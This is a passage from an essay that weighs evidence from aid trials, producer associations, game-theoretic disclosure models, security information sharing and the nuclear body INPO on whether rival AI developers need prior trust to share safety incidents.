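The kind of institution also matters. *History matters*, a study of Croatia with a similar design, examines the Military Frontier, a belt of land along the Ottoman border that the Habsburg army governed directly. People who live there today trust one another less and public authorities more, yet they bribe those authorities more often. The area is also poorer, and the Yugoslav war of the 1990s complicates any comparison. Still, the combination of trust and bribery recalls Hardin's complaint about confusing trust with trustworthiness.

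Becker and colleagues, like Guiso and colleagues, trace present attitudes to past institutions, and both sides of the dispute can cite this result. A defender of premise 2 can say that a new public body in a former free city starts with an advantage it did nothing to create, and a critic can reply that an earlier institution created that advantage. Both claims are true because they concern different institutions. But these effects took centuries, so the evidence is of little use to the founder of a new safety body, who wants to know whether the body can get its members to cooperate within a few years.

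### New committees in African villages

Aid agencies have spent billions of dollars trying to do this through community-driven development, in which an agency gives a community money for a school or a well and has residents set up a committee to choose and manage the project. The agencies hope that people who have run one project together will find the next one easier. In Liberia, Sierra Leone and Sudan, researchers had a random draw decide which communities took part. Apart from chance differences, those communities should have been much like the others at the start, so the researchers didn't have to guess whether the more trusting ones had volunteered.

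Fearon, Humphreys and Weinstein (2009), in *Can Development Aid Contribute to Social Cohesion after Civil War?*, studied an aid programme in northern Liberia, where about 85 per cent of the population had fled their homes at least once during the civil wars. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, held a public lottery to choose which 42 of 83 communities would receive the programme. Those communities elected development committees, which managed a project worth $2,000 to $4,000 and then one worth about $17,000.

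A few months after the programme ended, a separate organisation offered every community up to $420 for a project of its choice. The amount each community received depended on 24 randomly chosen residents. Each resident got about $5 in banknotes, close to a week's wages, and decided in private how much to give to the community. The researchers then multiplied the gift, by two for half the players and by five for the rest. In communities with the new committees, 71 per cent of players gave everything, compared with 62 per cent elsewhere. These communities earned 82.5 per cent of the available money, and the others 75.9 per cent. The programme increased gifts by about as much as raising the multiplier from two to five.

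The result is less secure than those figures suggest. Some of the communities were sections of larger towns, where people gave less, and fewer of these had won the lottery. Once Fearon and colleagues adjust for this, the gain in earnings falls from 6.5 percentage points to 4.3 and is no longer statistically significant at the usual level. It is also unclear how much of the giving was due to trust. In one community, leaders called a meeting after the researchers had left and asked people how much they had contributed. The researchers protected anonymity better in later games, but a player who expects such a meeting has good reason to give generously even without trusting the others.

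A later analysis of the experiment casts further doubt on the role of trust. In half of the communities all 24 players were women, and in the others 12 were men. Fearon, Humphreys and Weinstein (2015), in *How Does Development Assistance Affect Collective Action Capacity?*, report that the programme had an effect only in the mixed groups, and they find evidence that it worked by making communities better at mobilising people. They suggest that the women-only groups could already rely on traditional institutions that the programme had not touched. If so, the new committees supplied organisation where it was missing, which is closer to what the capable agents did in Krishna's Indian villages than to a growth of mutual trust.

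Casey, Glennerster and Miguel ran a larger trial in Sierra Leone, which they describe in *Reshaping Institutions* (2012). They randomly assigned 118 villages to a programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio) and used another 118 for comparison. Each GoBifo village received about $4,700, or roughly $100 per household, and a facilitator spent about a day a week there. The programme also tried to bring women and young adults into decisions, for example by requiring that one of the three signatories to the bank account be a woman.

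Casey and colleagues gave the villages three real tasks instead of a game. A village could get vouchers for building materials if it raised some money of its own. It also had to choose a gift collectively and decide how to allocate a valuable item among its residents. Researchers returned unannounced five months later, after the programme had ended, to see what had happened.

The programme worked well as a way of building things. Nearly all of the villages set up the organisations it called for, and residents confirmed 86.5 per cent of the 273 transactions that the researchers checked with them. Schools and latrines improved, trade increased, and households owned more. But GoBifo villages raised no more money in response to the voucher offer than other villages did. Their women were no more likely to attend or speak at community meetings, although many had gained experience of managing projects.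 Casey and colleagues found no evidence that collective action had improved beyond the activities the programme required.

Alexandra Avdeenko and Michael Gilligan studied a similar programme in Sudan, using games with real money and survey questions about social ties. *International Interventions to Build Social Capital* (2015) reports no detectable effect on residents' willingness to cooperate in the games or on their social networks. But residents did participate more in local affairs, and Avdeenko and Gilligan suggest that local government had become more open to them. People may therefore participate more because an institution lets them in, without trusting each other more.

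### Why the trials disagree

Funding does not explain why Liberia and Sierra Leone had different results, since Casey and colleagues calculate that both programmes spent between $4 and $4.50 per person per year. A likelier reason is that the committees made less difference to how villages were run in Sierra Leone. More than half of the comparison villages there already had a village development committee when the study began, and traditional chiefs in the GoBifo villages kept as much control over the committees as chiefs elsewhere had over similar bodies.

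The test in Sierra Leone was also harder, and probably closer to what a lasting institution has to do. Villages there had to collect money from poor households without help from programme staff, while players in Liberia had to give away money they had just received.

Chance and selective reporting may account for some of the disagreement. A programme like this could affect a hundred things, and a few of them will differ between two groups of villages by luck. In Sierra Leone, 7 of 96 measures already differed at the 90 per cent confidence level before the programme began. Casey and colleagues therefore fixed their outcomes and methods before they analysed the follow-up data, and they show that without such a plan they could have drawn either of two opposite conclusions about institutional change, both wrong. According to the Center for Effective Global Action's *A pre-analysis plan example*,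 a World Bank study without a registered plan found more positive effects, though it is hard to tell whether selective reporting was involved. Fearon and colleagues relied on a single game with a few closely related outcomes, which left them less room to pick favourable results.

Otherwise, the two trials found nearly opposite results. In *Development Assistance, Institution Building, and Social Cohesion after Civil War* (2009), a longer account of the Liberian programme, Fearon and colleagues claim strong evidence of greater social cohesion but only weak evidence of material benefit. Casey and colleagues found material benefits but no change in how people cooperate. The GoBifo committees built latrines and accounted for the money without any measurable growth in social capital. This result weakens both premise 2 and the hopeful reply that trust will follow once an institution is running.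 The founders of an AI safety body should probably plan to keep paying for its staff and monitoring rather than rely on trust developing.

These villages already had some trust. Players in the Liberian communities without a programme still gave about three-quarters of their money, and about two-thirds of people surveyed in Sierra Leone before GoBifo began said chiefdom officials could be trusted. None of the trials shows what happens when someone founds an institution among parties who deeply distrust each other.

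### Rival producers

Associations of producers in the same trade are a closer parallel to a body of AI developers than groups of villagers who share a well, because the producers, unlike most such villagers, compete with one another for customers.

Henry Farrell and Jack Knight examined industrial districts, areas where many small firms in one trade each do part of the work and depend on one another to do it properly. Emilia-Romagna, the most civic region in Putnam's study, is famous for them. In *Trust, Institutions, and Institutional Change* (2003), Farrell and Knight attribute the firms' cooperation to rules rather than to an old local culture. From these rules, many of them informal, a firm can learn how its partners are likely to behave and what it will lose by cheating. The rules depend on which firms have power over others. When some firms come to need their partners less, they can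 change the rules in their own favour, and the partners then have less reason to trust them. Such quick changes in trust would be hard to explain if it came from medieval habits.

Something similar could happen among AI developers. If one company got so far ahead that it had little to learn from the others, it would have less reason to share what it knew or to keep their secrets, even if the companies' engineers got on well. An agreement made while six firms are roughly equal may be hard to maintain if their positions later diverge.

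Charles Sabel's *Studied Trust* (1993) describes a deliberate attempt to create trust between firms that lacked it. Pennsylvania's state government supported groups of manufacturers and others in struggling industries who agreed to study their industry's condition together. Owners who had seen themselves as isolated competitors discovered that they had many of the same problems, and some came to describe their past dealings as a history in which cooperation was possible. Their first task was only to work out what was going wrong, so they did not have to hand over anything valuable at the beginning. AI developers could start similarly by analysing an accident that is already public. Sabel wrote while the programme was still young, so his account is better evidence of how such cooperation begins than of how long it lasts.

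Richard Locke's *Building Trust* (2001) follows two groups of producers over time. One made buffalo mozzarella in Campania, a region near the bottom of Putnam's civic index. Cheesemakers could save money by mixing in cow's milk, but every producer suffered when customers stopped believing the label. Some of the producers formed a consortium that set standards and inspected its members, and the law reserved the cheese's name for those who met the standards. The other group grew fruit for export on government-irrigated land around Petrolina, in north-east Brazil. One grower's bad mangoes could spoil a foreign market for the rest, so the growers founded an association that controlled quality.

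Neither place had much trust to start with. In Locke's account, a few producers begin to cooperate out of self-interest, public policy makes cooperation more worthwhile, and the producers then develop their own rules and monitoring. Trust grows as members see others keep to the rules. The initial motive can also come from a common reputation or a shared fright. Nuclear operators and chemical companies, for example, founded their safety bodies after disasters. But both of Locke's cases are successes, so they don't show how many similar associations collapsed because their members kept cheating.

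Still, two successes are enough to show that premise 2 is false as a rule about what must come first. They don't refute a weaker claim, that a history of cooperation gives a new institution a better start and that a few years of outside support may not make up for the lack of that history. The cheesemakers were also easier to monitor than AI developers with near misses to report would be, because a laboratory can detect cow's milk in mozzarella without the maker's help.

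## How rival firms cooperate with and without trust

Most of the evidence so far concerns villagers, voters and their governments, although Locke's mozzarella makers did compete for customers. Premise 3 applies that evidence to rival firms, which may lose business by helping one another. A simple game helps show how much trust they would need to cooperate, and how far monitoring could replace it.

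### A disclosure game for two firms

In this game, two AI developers each learn something about safety in every round, such as how an agent escaped a test environment. Each then decides whether to send the other a report, without knowing what the other will do. A report is worth b to the firm that receives it, and the sender loses c by sending it. That loss includes any help the report gives a competitor and the chance that it ends up as evidence in a lawsuit. Assume b > c > 0, so both firms gain if both share.

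If the firms play only once, sharing fails because, as in the earlier example of six firms, each is always better off by c if it withholds. Trust doesn't help, since even a firm that is certain its rival will share gets b by withholding and only b − c by sharing.

Playing again and again changes this, provided the firms care enough about the future. The discount factor δ measures how much they care: if δ is 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. Suppose each firm follows the rule "share until the other withholds", and after that never shares again. A firm that keeps to the rule earns b − c in every round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that withholds gets b once and nothing afterwards. Sharing therefore lasts if

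(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

This result assumes that a firm always notices when its rival withholds information and is sure that the rival follows the rule, but real developers could not be sure of either.

Take detection first. Suppose the rival certainly follows the rule but has only a chance q in each round of finding out that the firm withheld something. Otherwise it assumes there was nothing to report. Withholding once saves c, but it puts all later exchange at risk, and that exchange is worth δ(b − c)/(1 − δ). Sharing is the better choice if q times this amount is at least c, or

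q ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

Now suppose that firms always notice withholding, but that the firm doesn't know what kind of rival it has. It believes with probability p that the rival is a reciprocator, which follows the rule, and otherwise that the rival never shares. Sharing in the first round costs c against either kind, and leads to later exchange only with a reciprocator. The firm should share if p times the value of later exchange is at least c, so p has to reach exactly the same figure:

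p ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

In the formulas, p stands for trust and q for monitoring, which is a source of assurance. The table shows what they require when b = 10. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what a real report is worth.

| Cost of a report (c) | Lowest δ at which sharing can last | Lowest q, or lowest p, when δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

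If a firm loses 4 units by sending a report, it should try sharing even if it thinks there is only a 7 per cent chance that its rival will reciprocate, but if it loses 9, it has to be certain. Halving the loss from 8 to 4 cuts the trust required to a sixth, because the firm loses less if the rival sends nothing back and gains more from continued exchange. Anything that reduces the loss from disclosure, such as legal protection or the removal of names, therefore lowers the trust that two developers need before they start.

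If a firm is unsure whether it would detect withholding and whether its rival will reciprocate, sharing until it catches the rival withholding is worthwhile, compared with never sharing, when the product of the two probabilities, p × q, is at least the figure in the table. At a cost of 8, for example, a two-thirds chance of each is just enough. More monitoring can make up for less trust, but some of each is necessary, since even perfect monitoring gives a firm no reason to share with a rival that will certainly send nothing back. By contrast, a fine for withholding, imposed by an outside authority, gives a firm a reason to share even with a rival it expects nothing from.

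Sharing near misses remains difficult. If a rival would discover only one hidden near miss in a hundred, then with the same b and δ, sharing lasts only if the sender loses less than about 0.83 by reporting, or a twelfth of what the report is worth to the receiver. An intermediary that protects the sender well enough could bring the loss that low. Urging firms to trust one another could not make up for such a low detection rate, because p cannot rise above 1.

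### What the game leaves out

Sharing among six firms can require much more confidence in each partner than sharing between two. Suppose that each of six developers sends its report to the other five, receives 10 in total if all of them share, and stops for good as soon as anyone withholds. A firm then needs to believe that all five of the others are reciprocators. If it judges each one independently, its confidence in each has to be at least 0.59 when a report costs 4 and 0.85 when it costs 8, compared with 0.07 and 0.44 for two firms. A group could avoid much of this problem by excluding a member that withholds and continuing to share among the rest, but it would have to know which member withheld.

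A race to a decisive lead would also make sharing harder. If there is a one-in-five chance in each round that one developer gets so far ahead that exchange stops, a firm should value the next round at 0.72 instead of 0.9. At a cost of 4, the belief it needs before sharing rises from 0.07 to 0.26, and at a cost of 8 no amount of trust or monitoring is enough. The Italian firms Farrell and Knight studied had a similar difficulty when some came to need their partners less.

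The game also assumes that the receiver can recognise a report and judge its value. A developer could technically follow the rule by sending a trivial finding each month and withholding serious ones. Its rivals might never notice, or they might wrongly suspect an honest developer that had little to report that month. If firms respond to every suspicion by ending the exchange permanently, honest members will eventually cause a collapse by accident, so a real group would need milder penalties, like those in Ostrom's irrigation systems.

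### Trust as one incentive among several

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all writing as members of OpenAI, applies a similar analysis to a broader problem. In this version, a company cooperates by spending enough on safety, security and the social effects of its systems, and defects by cutting that spending to develop faster.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Cooperation is more likely when a company is confident that others will cooperate, which the paper calls "high trust". It is also more likely when the company would gain a lot if everyone cooperated, lose little if it cooperated alone, and gain little by exploiting a company that cooperates, and when everyone would do badly if nobody cooperated. Only the first condition is about trust, which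 the paper defines broadly as the probability that the other company will cooperate for whatever reason. Under this definition, a company trusts its rival even if it expects the rival to cooperate only to avoid a heavy fine.

On this account, a company should cooperate if p × A + (1 − p) × B > p × C + (1 − p) × D, where p is the probability that the other company cooperates. A is what the company gets if both cooperate, B if it cooperates alone, C if only the other does, and D if neither does. In the repeated disclosure game with a cost of 4, A is 60, B is −4, C is 10 and D is 0, so the inequality holds once p exceeds 0.07. In a single round, A is only 6 and no value of p is high enough, so trust is useful because of the future gains from cooperation.

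Askell and colleagues also argue that trust and incentives affect each other. If a company learns that its rival now has more to gain by cooperating, it has reason to expect the rival to cooperate more, which makes cooperating more worthwhile for the company too. This counts against premise 2, because a change in fines or costs can start this process among companies with little trust. Suspicion can also spread, since one company's visible suspicion gives the others reason to be suspicious in turn. They suggest that companies open up gradually, so that each has little to gain by cheating at any one step.

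Cooperation may be harder when the leading companies are close together, because a small saving on safety could then decide who wins. But a company with a large lead may lose interest in its rivals' reports. Both could be true, because maintaining safety standards and sharing reports are different kinds of cooperation. Closely matched companies have the most to learn from each other, but also the most to gain by spending less on safety.

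Askell and colleagues describe what would have to change for companies to cooperate, but they don't estimate any of the payoffs or settle whether AI developers are already close to the necessary conditions. They also acknowledge that companies may find it hard to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

### Free-riding on security information

Computer security is a closer parallel to incident sharing. Governments have encouraged companies to set up sector bodies to exchange information about attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each spend money to prevent a breach. When one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other.

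Suppose each firm would spend 10 on security on its own, and half of what each spends benefits the other when they share. In the simplest version of the model, each then spends 6.67 and is exactly as safe as before, because 6.67 plus half of the other's 6.67 is 10. If somebody can compel them to share, both firms save a third of their security spending. In more general versions, the level of security may rise or fall, but each firm's total expected cost, including losses from breaches, still falls.

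When the firms choose for themselves whether to share, each has an incentive to stop. If one stops while the other continues, the one that stops needs to spend only 5, and its partner has to spend 10. Once both have stopped, each spends 10 again. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share unless something else rewards it for doing so.

In this model, firms withhold information even without rivalry. It assumes that a breach at one firm brings the other no extra business and that sharing doesn't affect the sender's reputation. A firm withholds because a partner that receives good information will do less research of its own and have less to send back. Competition and fear of embarrassment would give firms further reasons to withhold. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident,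 and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified one of the sector bodies.

The remedy they examine is to charge each member for the losses that the others suffer, and to pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully. Each firm then has a reason to protect the others as carefully as itself. This gives members assurance without requiring them to trust one another, but the body that runs the scheme must be able to verify losses and predict what they would have been under full sharing. That is difficult when some of the harm from an AI failure falls on the public and is hard to price.

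The firms in this model also decide only once how much to share, so neither can punish the other later. The conclusion is therefore close to that of the one-round disclosure game, and repeated dealings might well produce a better result. Gordon and colleagues recognise that people in such organisations share information informally through personal relationships. They describe this sharing as useful but unpredictable and short-lived, leave it out of the model, and concentrate on arrangements that firms have formally approved.

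Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by taking customers into account. In their model, two firms with competing products each choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. A firm that shares risks losing customers if news of its breaches leaks. But its information also makes the rival's product safer and more attractive to customers, so the rival can raise its price. The first firm then has less need to keep its own price down.

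Under these assumptions, one firm's sharing encourages the other to share more. Close competitors also share more than distant ones, because they gain more when price competition eases. This contradicts the common belief that fierce competition always discourages disclosure. But the result depends on customers responding well. If one firm's disclosures make people warier of its rival's products too, neither firm shares anything.

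It is unclear which case applies to AI. News that six developers exchange safety findings might reassure a bank considering their systems, while a leaked account of an escaped agent could put the bank off all six. The sharing that the model predicts would not benefit everyone, since some of the firms' profit comes from higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose find that a public body concerned with everyone's welfare would still want more sharing than the firms would choose.

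They also describe a leak that damaged confidence in an intermediary. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws, after accusing it of passing information to third parties. In terms of the disclosure game, the company had concluded that it stood to lose more by sending a report than it had supposed, though it may have trusted its competitors as much as before.

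### Know-how trading among steel mills

Some competitors share information without a compulsory scheme. Eric von Hippel's *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) examined American mini-mills, which melt scrap and turn it into steel products. Many of them sold nearly identical goods, so a cheaper way of making steel was worth a lot. Von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest firms, at six others chosen at random, and at an eleventh, Quanex, which people in the industry had described as unusual.

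All of the mills except Quanex said they routinely traded technical secrets with other firms, including some direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone someone at another mill whom he had met at a conference. Some mills even trained a competitor's workers without charge or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Quanex, which made specialty steels, said it had nothing to learn from the others, though some of them disagreed.

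The engineers expected a return for what they shared, though nobody kept exact accounts. A manager at Bayou Steel said that how much he told another firm depended on what it knew, and that exchange "must be reciprocal". Chaparral let visitors into its plant only if they would let Chaparral into theirs. Von Hippel could not check these reports independently, but managers at different firms described much the same practice in detail.

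He explains it with a version of the disclosure game. A piece of know-how earns a firm R if its trading partner has it too, and an extra amount, ΔR, if the firm keeps it secret. When two firms exchange one piece each, each gains R and gives up ΔR, so R corresponds to b and ΔR to c. Trading is usually profitable in the long run if R is greater than ΔR. He leaves out discounting, which would make the condition stricter. Most industrial secrets seem to meet the condition, because a competent rival could work them out with some time and money, so keeping them secret would gain a firm little. A mill that refused to help would also have to solve more of its own problems.

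Evidence from the aerospace industry helps test this explanation. Engineers there told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely. When an important government contract was coming up, they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won it, and they started again after the award. Presumably they liked and trusted one another about as much before the award as after it, but before it, helping a rival could lose their own firm the contract.

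If AI developers behave the same way, they will be least willing to share information just before a major release, when a warning about a new kind of failure might be most useful. Members of a joint body could agree in advance which findings they must report even then. The body could also send out the warning but delay passing on commercially sensitive details.

Von Hippel mentions safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry, as a case in which wide sharing may help the firms that share. If every company suffers when one of them has an accident, keeping a warning secret brings no advantage, and the competitive part of c may even be negative. Safety information therefore looks easier to trade than a method for making cheaper steel, although an incident report, unlike such a method, may embarrass the firm that shares it and help others sue.

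The mini-mill engineers could also judge what they received. An engineer who got bad advice about a furnace would find out as soon as he tried it, and he could tell from a colleague's questions whether that colleague knew enough to be worth helping. Developers can sometimes test a report in the same way, by looking for the same flaw in their own systems, but they can't check for incidents that a rival never reported. Steel firms could tolerate such omissions because nobody had promised to share everything, and a mill could trade with whoever was useful. A safety body especially needs to hear about the worst failures, which its members have the most reason to hide.

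The engineers' interests also differed somewhat from those of their employers. One mill earned an extra $140 a ton from a minor innovation in rolling steel until its production staff explained it to a competitor at an industry meeting, which infuriated the sales department. Von Hippel found that engineers in some other industries traded information almost in secret, and that top managers didn't always know or approve. Friendly safety researchers at rival AI companies might likewise share more than their lawyers would allow, but the exchange would be fragile because it could end if one of them changed jobs or management told them to stop.

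### Friendship and collusion

In the steel industry, personal trust is hard to separate from the expectation of getting help in return, because the engineers chose people they trusted who could also help them. In *Friendships among competitors in the Sydney hotel industry*, Ingram and Roberts (2000) studied personal ties more directly by asking which managers of competing hotels were friends and comparing the answers with each hotel's yield (revenue per available room).

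Hotels whose managers had friends among their competitors earned considerably more, and more still if those competitors were also friends with one another. Friendship was more common between managers of competing hotels than between managers whose hotels didn't compete, which suggests that rivalry need not prevent friendship. Competitors have the same problems and often know the same people.

Part of the benefit may have come from trust. In *Business Friendships*, Ingram and Zou attribute the practical benefits of such relationships to trust, empathy and sympathy, so a manager might help a friend even when nobody would notice if he didn't. But the extra benefit of a close-knit group also fits Coleman's idea of closure, since a manager who misleads one friend will soon have to face the others in the group. Successful managers may also attract more friends, which would explain some of the association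 between friendship and good results.

The study gives premise 3 its best support because it shows that friendships between managers can help competing firms, just as social ties can help choirs and villages. But it doesn't show that the hotels needed friendship to cooperate, and a hotel's revenue doesn't measure how well it serves anyone else.

According to Ingram and Roberts, friendship raises revenue partly by reducing competition. Hotel managers who are friends may be less inclined to undercut each other, and guests then pay more for their rooms, as customers do in Coleman's price-fixing example. Westphal and Zhu cite evidence that friendships between the chief executives of competing firms can make collusion easier, although such friendships have become rarer. They describe how a firm without one can instead appoint a friend of a competitor's chief executive to its board.

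AI developers that trusted one another completely could collude on more than prices. They could agree to say nothing about a weakness in all their systems, or to give a regulator the same reassuring account. An outsider would see the same frequent meetings and good relations whether the companies were sharing warnings or hiding them. Competition law limits what rivals may discuss partly because of such dangers. More trust among the members of a safety body is therefore good for the public only if they use it for safety, and someone outside the group needs to be able to check that they do.

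### Private sanctions in two merchant communities

In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein studied how Coleman's diamond merchants enforce their agreements. Much of the enforcement depends on written rules. Members of the New York Diamond Dealers Club agree to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of suing one another, and the club can fine, suspend or expel a member who breaks its rules.

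The diamond dealers' club keeps an arbitration case and its outcome secret as long as the losing dealer pays what he owes. If he refuses, the club displays his picture in the trading hall and informs diamond exchanges in other countries, and he then has difficulty finding anyone who will deal with him. The prospect of keeping a case secret gives dealers a reason to accept the arbitrators' decisions and comply with them. The ordinary courts will also enforce an arbitration award if necessary.

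A joint safety institution might borrow this arrangement. It could keep a developer's incident confidential as long as the developer fixed the problem and warned the other members. If the developer didn't, the institution could disclose the failure to all members or to a regulator. The main difficulty is that the penalty would be weaker. A diamond dealer shut out of the exchanges may lose his livelihood, but an AI developer that leaves a safety body loses only the information other members would have shared, which may be worth very little to a company that believes it is ahead of them.

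*Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), by the economic historian Avner Greif, describes a less formal arrangement among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. A merchant had to entrust goods to an agent in a distant port, who could easily steal them or lie about the price. According to Greif, the traders hired agents from within their own group, told one another how those agents had behaved, and all refused to employ an agent who had cheated any of them.

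The disclosure game shows why collective punishment would be so effective. Suppose a firm deals separately with five others, each report costs 8 and is worth 10, and δ is 0.9. If each partner acts alone, it needs a 44 per cent chance of noticing when the firm withholds a report to deter it from doing so. If all five stop dealing with the firm when any one catches it, each needs only an 11 per cent chance. The lower figure assumes that partners detect cheating independently, tell one another the truth, and all carry out the punishment, even if some would rather keep dealing with the firm.

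Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute that the Maghribi traders shunned cheats as a community. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), they reread the evidence and found little sign of this, but did find merchants taking disputes to courts and doing business with people outside the group. Greif published a reply defending his interpretation the same year, and readers who don't know the traders' letters should probably treat the case as unsettled.

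The dispute bears more on whether cooperation needs law than on whether it needs trust. In Greif's account, agents behaved well largely because they would lose future business if they cheated, and in Edwards and Ogilvie's, merchants could also turn to the courts. In neither account did merchants have to rely on goodwill alone. But if Edwards and Ogilvie are right, one of the most famous examples of private enforcement was backed by public enforcement, as the diamond trade is. AI developers would then have less reason to expect that their own club could work without the law.

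### Whether contracts drive out trust

Monitoring and penalties seem to partly replace trust, but they might also affect how much trust there is. If a company shares its findings because a contract requires it, its rivals may learn nothing about whether it would share them voluntarily.

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested this idea in two laboratory experiments, reported in *The Effects of Contracts on Interpersonal Trust* (2002). Participants played games in pairs, in which one had to decide whether to rely on the other. Some could use binding contracts, which guaranteed cooperation, and others only non-binding ones, which amounted to promises. Binding contracts worked well, but trust dropped sharply when the experimenters removed them. Participants seem to have credited their partner's good behaviour to the contract instead of to the partner. Those who had used non-binding contracts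 had more reason to credit their partner, and their trust fell less when the contracts were removed.

Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger found a different pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed managers whose companies bought information services from suppliers (*Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, 2002). Companies with more detailed, customised contracts tended to have more "relational governance", meaning open communication, sharing and a readiness to solve problems together. Both were associated with greater satisfaction with the supplier. A good contract sets out what happens when circumstances change, so the two sides have less to quarrel about and can be more flexible.

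The survey can't show whether the good relationship or the detailed contract came first, since two companies that get on well may find it easier to negotiate a detailed contract. Its companies were also buyers and suppliers, who want the same transaction to succeed, not competitors. The experiments are much better at establishing cause and effect, but their participants dealt with each other only briefly, under contracts that did nothing except secure cooperation.

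The findings conflict less than they seem to. Malhotra and Murnighan mainly show what happens when a contract is removed, while Poppo and Zenger describe contracts that were still in force and helped people work together. A safety body could allow for both by requiring a limited set of disclosures and leaving the rest to its members' discretion, so that they have some chance to show good faith. This evidence suggests it would be risky to require full sharing for a trial period and then remove the requirement in the hope that the companies had learned to trust one another.

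## Nuclear power and chemicals: peer pressure with and without sanctions

AI developers are planning a standing body to oversee its own members' safety, which is quite different from steel engineers trading favours by phone. American nuclear utilities and chemical companies each built such a body after a disaster. The utilities could punish a member that fell behind, but the chemical companies hardly could, so comparing them gives a rough test of premise 4, that nothing can replace trust in the sharing of incidents.

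Both industries had similar reasons to act. The public often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one plant hurts them all. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study of car recalls in which General Motors lost more market value than Ford or Chrysler when one of those two issued the recall. It also quotes the founding chairman of the nuclear body, who said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." A company in that position wants its rivals to be safe whether or not it trusts them. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, says they have appeared in industries that citizens and government think lack self-control or can't be trusted.

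### How the utilities founded INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, and the operators had misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. That reactor was running at low power and came to no serious harm. At Three Mile Island a valve also stuck open, and the operators made the same mistake. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, found that the lesson of Davis-Besse had never reached them. Whatever trust existed among nuclear utilities and their suppliers in 1979 was not enough to ensure that they passed on the warning.

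The utilities then moved quickly. One of the founders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that many in the industry had seen the need for it by April and May. The utilities formally established INPO that December, according to *Our history*, a page from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They were also under outside pressure. Pate recalls in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* that the Kemeny Commission had concluded that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry must set and police its own standards.

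Utility chief executives sat on INPO's board, and they chose an admiral, E. P. Wilkinson, as its first president. The navy has remained a source of leaders. World Nuclear News' *INPO chooses new leader* reports the appointment of Robert Willard, who had commanded two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. This shared background probably helped people accept INPO's judgement. A defender of the trust-first view could count that as prior trust, but it is confidence in the inspector rather than in the other utilities.

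### From inspection to suspension

INPO and its members first write performance objectives, which are often stricter than the law. Plants then send in data on equipment, power output and unusual events. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive explains that a station can compare its reactors with one another, and a company's head office can compare its plants with the rest of the industry.

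About every two years a team visits each site for a five- or six-week inspection, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The team includes engineers from other utilities. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the industry lent it more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006, and that employees on longer loans made up about a third of its technical staff. Like Ostrom's irrigators, these monitors are also users, so an engineer who overlooks a fault exposes his own company to the consequences. He may also see something worth copying at his own company.

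At the end, the team briefs the utility's chief executive. INPO then sends a report that lists what the plant must improve, with an overall grade from 1 (best) to 4. INPO later checks that the plant has made the changes. Arkansas Nuclear One went from a 3 to a 1 in two years, according to IBEW, the electrical workers' union.

The reports are confidential. Members may not pass them to outsiders or use what they learn for commercial advantage, and they avoid bringing INPO documents into lawsuits. But Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO's early years, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how every utility had scored, by name. An executive whose plant came last had to sit among the few dozen people whose opinion mattered most to him professionally, and they had good reason to be annoyed, because an accident at his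 plant could ruin theirs.

If a member still does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and as a last step INPO can suspend the member. INPO had never needed to do this by 2007, but it says suspension would make it harder for a utility to get insurance and so to keep operating. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, have also authorised INPO to show the insurer their evaluation reports, so a bad report can cost a utility money long before INPO considers suspending it.

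The Price-Anderson Act creates another financial tie. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a limit. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that the utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they were in effect insuring one another. That may overstate the importance of one cause, but the rule gave each utility a direct interest in the others' maintenance.

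The NRC backs up this system with its power to shut a plant down. INPO doesn't give the NRC each plant's results, but it encourages the plant to show them to NRC staff on site. If INPO finds a defect that federal rules require someone to report, it tells the utility, and if the utility doesn't report it, INPO must make sure the NRC receives a report. So INPO promises to keep its opinion of how well a company runs its plant secret, but that promise doesn't extend to legal violations.

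### Peach Bottom

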